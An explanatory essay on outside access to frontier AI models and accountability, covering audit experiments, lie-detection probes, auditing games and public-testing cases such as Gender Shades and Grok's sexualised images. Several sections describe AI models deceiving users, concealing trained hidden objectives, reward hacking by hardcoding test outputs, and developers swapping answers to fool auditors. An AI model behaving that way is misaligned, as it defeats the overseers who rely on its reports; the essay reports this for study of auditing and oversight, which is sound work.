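# Does outside access to advanced AI improve public oversight and accountability?

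## What access is, and how it could make AI companies answerable

Outside access to artificial intelligence (AI) means access to AI models, or to information about them, for people who do not work for the company that made the models. A government official who tests a chatbot before its release has outside access. So does a journalist with an ordinary subscription, though much less. Access matters for public oversight because a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and also hold most of the evidence about how those models behave. The companies know what went into the training data and what their own tests found, while regulators, reporters, academics and campaign groups rely on what the companies sell, publish or agree to show.

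No general rule determines who gets access to what. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes the standards for access as fragmented, with companies setting them ad hoc for different groups while governments try to regain some control. Whether wider access would make the companies more answerable depends partly on what "answerable" means.

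### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability narrowly enough to check against real cases. He described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge what it hears, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but an actor can be any organisation, including an AI company. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional body or a journalist.

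Bovens argues that being held to account differs from merely handing over information because it carries the possibility of consequences. These can include bad publicity as well as fines. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, often have no power to punish anyone but still get people redress. Audit offices expose waste and leave parliament to apply the pressure. A company that publishes a safety report for the general public has not yet accounted to anybody, because nobody in particular can question it about the report and act on the answers.

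On this definition, transparency is only a precondition of accountability. The AI industry sometimes makes a stronger claim. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI's proposal for American law, states "Transparency creates accountability", although it also calls for independent oversight. The definition also makes it doubtful whether interest groups and charities are full forums, because they often cannot impose anything on the organisations they watch. Bovens leaves open how many of them qualify. Many of the outsiders who examine AI models work for universities or non-profits and are in the same position. They can supply evidence to a forum without being one themselves.

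### Four steps from access to consequence

For outside access to lead to accountability, someone outside the company has to get access, use it to find something and make the finding known. Then someone with power over the company has to impose a consequence, such as a penalty, a cancelled contract or an order to change the product.

Research on corruption has a similar chain. Lindstedt and Naurin (2005), in *Transparency and Corruption*, separate three things that people tend to run together: information being available, information actually reaching a broad public, and a sanction. They start from a simple inequality. An official will take a bribe if

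B > P × C

where B is the benefit the official expects, P the probability of having to answer for it and C the cost of doing so. Opening the records can raise P, but only if people read the records, spread what they find and have some institution through which to punish. If C is close to zero, no amount of exposure changes the official's sum. The inequality also shows that access can work without anyone finding anything, so long as the official expects that someone would.

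Lindstedt and Naurin tested the idea on 107 countries, using press freedom as a proxy for transparency. A freer press was associated with markedly less corruption in countries with fair elections and an educated population. Where both were weak, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. Their data are ratings of perceived corruption in states, so the result is a reason to look for the same pattern among AI companies, but it doesn't prove the pattern holds there. Problems are also harder to find in AI, because a corrupt payment usually leaves a record, while a fault in a model may leave no trace until someone enters a prompt that triggers it.

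In an invented case, a city's housing office puts a company's chatbot on its website, and the chatbot wrongly tells some tenants facing eviction that they cannot appeal. A tenants' group suspects this, but it cannot test the chatbot if the company's terms of use forbid systematic testing and the company closes the group's account. If the group keeps its account, it may ask two hundred questions in English, get two hundred correct answers and give up, because the fault appears only in Spanish. If it does test in Spanish and finds the fault, the company can still block publication if the group signed a contract allowing that in exchange for access. Even if a newspaper prints the story, tenants will keep getting the wrong answer if the housing office does nothing and no regulator has authority to act.

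The company itself was in control in two of those four failures, the closed account and the blocked publication. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) warn about both in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). They write that whoever controls access can in practice veto any scrutiny, and that a developer that can stop examiners from informing others can keep the results from having any effect. Editorial control is the power to cut, change or block what an outside evaluator publishes. An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its practices and is independent of that company. Publication is also not enough without a competent audience. *Transparent to whom?* concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience.

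### Examining a model and using one

People want access to AI for two purposes, and they often use the same words for both. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) begin *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* by separating two meanings of "AI forensics". In much of the literature, the term means using AI to help with an investigation, for instance to sort through seized files. They use it to mean investigating an AI system after something has gone wrong.

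An examiner needs one particular model, ideally the exact version that caused the trouble, and may need to see inside it. An overseer who wants a tool, such as an auditor with forty thousand contracts to read, can use any model that is good enough, from any supplier. A company can provide plenty of one kind of access and little of the other. For example, it can sell a regulator a thousand subscriptions without opening any of its records. The two users also have different concerns about safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The examiner wants to know whether safeguards work, while the overseer may find that they obstruct a legitimate job that looks alarming.

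The purposes can overlap, as when an investigator uses one model to examine another. They can also conflict, since a regulator that depends on a company's model for its daily work has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

### What an outsider can be allowed to see

Black-box access lets someone send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but nothing else. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to the way most people use ChatGPT. They argue that auditors, including journalists and non-profits that the company has not hired, should get at least this much access. Their reasons are that a model's response to a query is firm evidence about that model, that the same test works on systems built in different ways, and that the company need not reveal its technology. They concede that black-box tests cannot show what the developers intended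 or whether they followed good practice.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe three limits of testing a system only through its inputs and outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers must guess which ones matter. They cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

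White-box access is the ability to inspect or modify a model's internals. The most important internals are the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The internals also include activations, the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input. With white-box access, an examiner can search methodically for inputs that make the model fail, or study the internal mechanism behind a bad answer. The examiner can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. For example, an examiner might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which outsiders can run any analysis they like on the model but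 cannot copy the weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. Releasing one gives everyone white-box access without having to apply for it. The release doesn't necessarily reveal how the company made the model, because a company can publish the weights and keep the training data private.

That other material is background information: training data, documents, logs, internal test results and interviews with staff. Outsiders can use it to learn things that testing the model cannot reveal, such as what the company knew before release and who decided to go ahead. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want auditors to see governance records and how the company allocates computing power. They point out that a model the company uses only internally can cause harm, and an outsider testing public products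 would never encounter it.

An investigator may have one of these kinds of access without the others, such as the weights without the training data, or logs without the instructions the model was following. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and its own instructions to the assistant. The company that supplied the model has the weights and the training data. The regulator, brought in afterwards, has the clearest authority to judge but sees only what the assistant said to clients, so it has the least confidence of the three in its conclusions.

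The time evaluators get also matters. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat time as a separate dimension of access, and report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access and have days, not weeks, to work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the release. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a model with a leap in capabilities might call for white-box access and comprehensive information.

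Deeper access creates risks for the company and sometimes for everyone else. An evaluator who learns how the safeguards work could leak how to get round them, and a version of the model without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Companies also cite trade secrets and personal data when they resist giving access, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026). Their experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* suggest that more model access is not always better.

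### Where people disagree

Most people in this debate want some kind of increased scrutiny of AI companies. They disagree about which step between access and accountability most needs fixing, and what risks they would accept to fix it.

Anderljung and colleagues argue that outsiders need to examine AI products because developers have reasons to misstate what they know about them and to avoid examining them too closely. Outsiders also bring different motives and expertise. Brundage and colleagues add that publishing more information is not a substitute, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Someone independent therefore has to see them on the public's behalf, much as a financial auditor does. In *Send them in*, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls for the American government to secure that access for third-party evaluators so they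 can investigate incidents and monitor companies' safety practices.

Others worry more about what public bodies can do with access. Moritz von Knebel argues in a policy brief for Mila, the Quebec AI institute, that a regulator that cannot check claims for itself comes to depend on the companies it oversees. To avoid this, public bodies need both expertise and their own AI capability. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warns of a "tokenocracy" in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). He argues that only those who can pay for tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, and for the chips that run the models will be able to do the research that holds the companies to account. *AI-enabled coups*, from the research group Forethought, similarly recommends sharing powerful capabilities with several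 independent parties, so that no small group can use exclusive access to seize power.

Some people argue that open release is the best aid to scrutiny because outsiders no longer need the company's permission to examine a model. Once they have downloaded the weights, the company can't choose its examiners or close their accounts, so it loses the veto that Anderljung and colleagues describe. Casper and colleagues note that most academic evaluation of AI has historically used models with openly available parameters and data. It is less clear that the best-known business backers of open weights, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, support them for the sake of scrutiny. In the Axios report *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) links the business appeal of open models to lower cost and customisation. The report also quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who was responding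 to regulatory proposals from Anthropic's chief executive: "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." His worry is closer to the argument from scrutiny, whose supporters and critics disagree largely about the risks of misuse.

Those risks are the main reason for the opposite policy, restricted release, which gives powerful models only to vetted users under conditions set by the company or a government. A model that helps a defender find weaknesses in software can help an attacker find them too, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A trusted access programme gives vetted users a version with fewer safeguards than the public one. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, apply the idea of restricted access to research, proposing that examiners get the minimum access sufficient for their work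 through a controlled interface. Anderljung and colleagues support restricted release and still think outside examination is necessary. It matters who does the vetting, because a company that chooses its own examiners regains the power to veto outside examination.

Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, doubt that visibility achieves much by itself. Exposure works on people who can be shamed or punished, and a powerful company may be immune to both. Seeing a system also doesn't guarantee understanding it, since engineers with complete access sometimes cannot explain what it did. They would have overseers study the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software, and ask who has the power to change it. Advocates of outside examination accept much of this. Anderljung and colleagues say that scrutiny has an impact only to the extent that it changes important decisions, and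 that regulators and the public may need more leverage over developers before it can. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes one way to provide that leverage. Public servants would have strong powers to gather information from the companies and discretion to act on what they learn, including by imposing consequences on a company that breaks the law.

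## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Cen and Alur argued that auditors need at least black-box access but left open when an auditor needs more. In November 2026, Goyal, Sarah Cen and a third researcher published experiments on that question. They measured how the quality of an audit changed as they varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries allowed, and the computing power available for analysing the answers. They varied all three because a company that refuses one might grant another. The auditor's needs depended heavily on what the auditor was trying to find out.

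### How the experiments work

Goyal and colleagues start with a question whose answer they already know, such as how differently a model treats two groups of people. They then build an automated auditor, a small neural network they call a probe, which takes whatever an auditor could obtain from the model and produces a verdict. They train the probe on cases with known answers and score it on new ones.

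Each probe has a fixed amount of three resources: access (ℓ), data (n) and compute (p). At the lowest level of access, the probe gets only the model's final answer. The next level adds the raw score or the probabilities behind that answer. Later levels add the activations of the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or transcripts, and compute is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

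The researchers train and score probes for every combination of the three. They also try different settings for the probe each time, because a badly designed one would make a useful resource look useless. P(ℓ, n, p) stands for the best score they get from a combination. Finally they join up all the combinations that score equally well, much as a map-maker joins points of equal height:

P(ℓ, n, p) = c

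If one of these lines connects deep access and few queries with shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade access for queries and do equally well. If the line runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the score. The scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because someone might design a better probe.

### Measuring a fairness gap

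The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between how often a model outputs "yes" for one group and for another. Each model has only one gap, so Goyal and colleagues needed many models to train the probe. They built 1,650 small binary classifiers and adjusted the training so that some had almost no gap and others had a wide one. The probe received 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, along with the classifier's responses.

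Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Using a bigger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Giving access to the hidden layers cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

A short calculation helps to explain why queries matter so much here. Suppose a lender's model approves about half of all applicants, and an auditor sends it n invented applications, half from each group. The approval rate the auditor measures in one group has a variance of about 0.25 ÷ (n/2), which is 0.5/n. The variances of the two groups add up, so the difference between the rates has a variance of 1/n, and

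standard error of the gap ≈ 1/√n

With 100 queries, the standard error is 10 percentage points. A lender with no gap would then appear to have a gap of 10 points or more in about a third of audits, so no regulator could build a case on that result. Using sixteen times as many queries, 1,600, cuts the standard error to a quarter of that, 2.5 points, and a measured gap of 10 points is then four standard errors from zero.

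This calculation doesn't use the model's internals, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor can see in the replies. Activations might show how the model reached an approval, but the auditor can count approvals without them. The auditor still lacks the model's answers to applications nobody has sent, so a regulator with this kind of question should ask for permission to test in bulk before it asks for the weights. The calculation assumes that the invented applications resemble real ones and that the lender passes on the model's actual answers.

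### Catching a developer who swaps the answers

The second task drops the assumption that the developer is honest. The developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input that gets the opposite answer. For example, an auditor might ask about an applicant whom the model rejects and receive its response to a similar applicant whom it accepts. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more small classifiers for this task. To make the swaps hard to detect, they chose substitutes that were close to the original input and that the model classified with similar confidence. When they didn't match confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect the swaps almost perfectly.

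The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

With only yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A yes is a possible answer to the original query, so it doesn't look wrong. On average, the raw score added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps details of the input that later layers have lost. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, but that figure includes probes with a single query per model, which did little better than guessing at any level of access. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

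So for some questions, no number of queries can make up for a lack of access. The experiment left out one remedy. An auditor can send the same queries through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers, but only if the product is already on sale.

### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used four existing open-weight language models, Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. In one, a user asks whether Bishkek is the name of a city, and Llama, instructed to deceive, replies that it is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The dataset keeps only statements that the model gets right under neutral instructions, so a wrong answer here counts as a lie rather than ignorance. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction to deceive.

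A small probe trained on the text alone of 3,000 transcripts had an average score ranging from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. Across the four models, access to the first hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each layer after it added 0.01 or less. More transcripts helped, but they did not quite replace the first layer. With 3,000 transcripts and the probabilities of the words in each reply, but no hidden layer, the probe scored 0.90. Adding one hidden layer raised the score to 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. On Mistral, however, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layer, and deeper layers continued to help, so a legal requirement calibrated on one model could be wrong for another.

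The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, a user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question, and the model lies by choosing a different letter from the one it normally gives. On those lies, the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, about the same as random guessing.

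Extra access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. Llama's probe scored 0.57 on the multiple-choice lies with access to the word probabilities, but 0.49 with access to all the hidden layers. At every access level that included hidden layers, extra transcripts also lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies, by 0.015 to 0.028. Goyal and colleagues think the probes were learning details specific to the lies they were trained on, possibly including traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor examining a new model does not know what sort of deception to expect, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well such a detector would perform.

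### Searching for an unknown fault

In all three tasks the auditor knows what to measure. Real auditors often know less and may have only a suspicion that something is wrong with a model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra look for flaws from a similar starting point. They took 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare and planted a flaw in 24 of them, such as a group of patients whose risk the model understates. GPT-6 Astra could only send in invented patients and read the predictions, but it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. When Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two models without flaws, its description of what those models computed hardly improved.

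That is a good result for black-box access, but many of the other problems that GPT-6 Astra reported were trivial or absent. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed, mostly because they described something real but small. In 15% of all the checkable reports, the researchers could not find the described problem in the model. GPT-6 Astra also listed more problems for the clean models than for the flawed ones. The task was easier because the planted flaws were large and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for those three kinds found all 24.

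The stroke models take 25 inputs, but a chatbot accepts any text, so there are far more inputs on which a fault could go unnoticed. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran an auditing game with a language model that they had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets high marks in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Teams who did not know the objective competed to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data discovered the objective, and the team that could only send queries did not.

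One team's failure is weak evidence. The comparison also cannot separate the benefit of examining the model's weights from the benefit of reading its training data, since the team with the weights had both. The distinction matters in negotiations because a company could show an auditor the training data without giving access to the weights.

Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the search many times. They made 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the version it was examining, and in most runs it had one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

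The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box tools that used a second AI model to write a varied set of prompts, and they raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some model versions and hindered the investigator with others. On the versions with the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, the success rate with these tools was nearly four percentage points lower than with chat alone.

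The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was part of the problem. One version of the audited model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A white-box tool found internal features related to the format of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and dated by the standards of late 2026, so a better investigator might make better use of the same evidence.

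The successful black-box tools also needed more than an ordinary chat window. One made the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and another made it write the user's next message. Two auditors with "black-box access" may therefore be able to run quite different tests. On the hardest versions, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### The dispute over black-box audits

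Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that no audit could be rigorous with black-box access alone. Their most far-reaching argument is that, although a query can reveal a failure, no finite number of queries can rule one out without further assumptions.

One example is a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can collect conversations in which it does not. An auditor who can also see the model's activations can train a detector to tell from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the detector fails, the model probably has no internal record of the user's politics to act on, which is stronger evidence against pandering than the conversations alone. How much stronger depends on the quality of the detector, since detectors can also fail for other reasons, as they did with unfamiliar lies.

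In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, Cathy O'Neil rejected all five limitations that Casper and colleagues had listed. O'Neil, who audits algorithms commercially, thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and engineers should work out where and why. An auditor who shows that an algorithm treats Black patients badly has done the job. She argues that auditors who were also paid to repair faults would have a reason to look for repairable ones. She does not mind how a model reasons internally as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests, and she considers almost all explanations of algorithms nonsense.

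On the number of possible inputs, O'Neil says she doesn't have to guess which ones to try, because she works from all the historical data she can get and sees how a system treated actual people. Companies provide the data, or regulators require it. This is more than black-box access, because the records are background information that a journalist with a subscription does not have, and an unreleased model has no such records.

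The two sides largely have different audits in mind. O'Neil's example of badly treated patients resembles the fairness gap, where the experiments support her. Casper and colleagues are also concerned with rare failures, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour), which may never appear in records of ordinary use. O'Neil's position is weakest when the developer is dishonest. If a company can swap answers or edit the records, a consistent pass proves little, and in the second experiment yes-or-no outputs never exposed the swaps. Her criticism doesn't undermine Casper and colleagues' recommendation that auditors state what access they had, so that readers can judge how much a clean result shows.

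### From the laboratory to a real audit

Goyal and colleagues could train their probe on 1,155 classifiers whose fairness gaps they had measured, and on thousands of replies labelled for lies. A regulator will not receive labelled examples of a new frontier model's lies, so it would have to use a detector trained on other models or other lies.

Lies were also common in the data, making up 41% to 60% of the transcripts, depending on the model. Suppose instead that one reply in a thousand is a lie, and that a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, roughly what the best probes achieve on familiar lies. In 100,000 replies, it would catch 95 of the 100 lies but also flag 4,995 honest replies. Someone would have to check about 53 honest replies for each lie caught, and a company could fairly object to a penalty based on the flags alone.

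The deepest access in these experiments is also more limited than "white-box" may suggest. It included the model's activations, but not fine-tuning, training data or internal documents. The small gains from later layers therefore don't show how much those other kinds of access would help.

Success rates on planted faults could overstate how often auditors would catch faults that develop by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly to have one behaviour may leave traces that make the behaviour easier to detect.

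Nobody was trying to limit the inquiry in these experiments. The researchers chose their own questions, ran each combination of resources 64 times and decided what to publish. By contrast, the three outsiders who investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI in 2026 had six days and could not query the main model involved.

### Three levels of access

Evaluators who negotiate with a company have to ask for something specific. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, each combining model access, information and time.

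| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; the option to switch filters off | The model's standing instructions, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1 plus settings for tools and data access, and detailed descriptions of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 working days |
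| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to activations and to the filters themselves | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

Even AL1 goes well beyond what a customer gets. An evaluator who can switch off the filters can find out whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or the filters are blocking the answer. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice, which they call "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, though they accept that others may read the code differently. They thought companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. But two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week to test it, which is too short even for AL1.

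They also doubt that one aspect of access can replace another. A backdoor, for instance, may be very hard to find through queries even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. They accept that one aspect can partly compensate for another, since word probabilities give more precise results from fewer samples and so save time. Goyal and colleagues are more hopeful about such trades, but their results support them only for some questions. An auditor measuring a fairness gap would gain little from AL3 but much from a high query limit, which none of the three levels specifies. The case for AL3 is stronger for hidden behaviours, but it is mostly untested. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, the evidence for white-box methods came from open models, and no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed one.

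## Public testing with ordinary access: face recognition and Grok

Few outsiders get even AL1, the shallowest of those three levels. Most work with what any customer can buy or anyone can see. That has been enough to expose serious faults in AI products. After one early audit of face analysis software, the companies involved quickly reduced the faults it had found.

### Gender Shades

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, later of Microsoft Research, tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose brand is Face++. The software labels the face in a photograph as male or female. They had the same access as an ordinary software developer, through each company's application programming interface (API), which lets another firm's program send in a photograph and get a label back.

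Standard collections of test photographs were poorly suited to finding the fault. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of another, so a product could fail on many dark-skinned women and still get a high overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from photographs of members of parliament in African and European countries. About 46% of the people in it had darker skin and 45% were women. They calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

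All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. IBM's overall error rate was 12.1%, but its error rates for different groups varied by as much as 34.4 percentage points.

The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before *The New York Times* reported the results and named the companies. Similarly, computer security researchers often warn a company privately about a flaw and publish once it has had time to respond.

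In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added products from two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and a small face recognition firm called Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
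|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

### Whether the audit caused the improvement

Several facts suggest that Gender Shades led the companies to improve their products. IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers' private warning, and Microsoft and Megvii followed within about four months of IBM's release. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the paper when they announced their updates. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while the rate for lighter-skinned men hardly changed. The last fact is weaker evidence, because the products already made so few mistakes on lighter-skinned men that there was little left to improve.

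In August 2018, the products of Amazon and Kairos, the two companies that had not been named, still resembled the named companies' products from a year earlier. This is some evidence against the explanation that face analysis was improving everywhere and the named companies would have improved anyway, because Amazon and Kairos should then have improved too.

However, nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much they had changed. To isolate the effect of naming, a researcher would calculate

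effect = (fall in gap at named companies) − (fall in gap at unnamed companies)

The first term, the average fall in the named companies' gaps, is about 22 points. If Amazon's gap was already 31 points in 2017, the second term is zero and naming could account for the whole fall. If Amazon's gap had been 54 points in 2017, Amazon would have improved just as much without being named. A gap that large is unlikely, because it would have been far larger than any in the first audit, but a smaller improvement at Amazon is quite possible.

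The companies also differed in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru chose their targets partly for market share, and Kairos was much smaller than IBM or Microsoft. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so the audit had affected it too. With three companies in one group and two in the other, the comparison supports a causal effect but doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size.

The second audit named Amazon, which then released an updated product. *Saving Face* (2020) tested several face analysis tasks and found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which both had faced public audits. This is further evidence that naming companies works, but it also suggests that they may fix only what outsiders measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms from across the industry on a different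 task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A false match can lead police to the wrong person, so it may well matter more than a wrong gender label.

Outside testers could also check the companies' claims about their repairs. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99%. A customer who saw only IBM's figure would have had no reason to suspect such a large difference.

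No regulator ordered the companies to change their products. They mainly faced bad publicity, which counts as a consequence under Bovens's definition. Competition probably added to the pressure, because the audit named rivals side by side. The findings also reached people with formal power. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited them in letters to federal agencies about face recognition, and several American cities restricted the technology. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. Those decisions came during mass protests over racial justice, so the audit was only part of the reason for them.

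### Counting the images Grok made

Gender Shades tested products with photographs the researchers had chosen. Outsiders studying Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, mostly counted requests that other people had already made.

xAI also owned the social network X, where Grok had a public account. A user could reply to somebody else's photograph, ask for a change, and the account would post the altered picture for everyone to see. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. In the next nine it posted more than 4.4 million.

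Because Grok's account posted its pictures publicly, outsiders could collect them without help from xAI. They could not have done this with most chatbots, where only the user and the company see the replies.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology companies, made one of the first counts. On 2 January 2026 its researcher Paul Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted since 25 December, along with 50,000 posts mentioning Grok's account. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) used Google's Gemini model to record whether each image showed a person, and that person's apparent sex, age and state of dress. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud then checked these images by hand and found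 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing.

The posts also provided some evidence about consent. When users called on Grok in a reply, they were replying to someone else's post 97.5% of the time. But that figure covers every kind of request, including harmless questions, so it doesn't measure what share of the undressed pictures people made without permission.

A few days later Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, analysed 24 hours of the account's output. Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reports that Oh classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised.

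Two larger estimates followed on 22 January. Conger and colleagues at *The New York Times* got the total number of posts from an analytics company. They used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to classify whether the images were sexual, and they checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online abuse, also used AI to analyse a random sample of 20,000 images.

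| Who counted | Images examined | Period | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Oh | One day's output | Early January | Sexualised images | 85% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

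Chance in the sampling explains almost none of the differences. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's raw count as 12,995 sexualised images out of 20,000. For a random sample of that size,

standard error = √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.34 percentage points

so the 95% margin is only about 0.7 points either way. The choice of what to count matters far more. Conger and colleagues counted only women and meant their estimate to be conservative. CCDH counted everyone, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its definition depends on what a picture shows, not on whether the person in it agreed, so its total of 3 million is not a count of victims.

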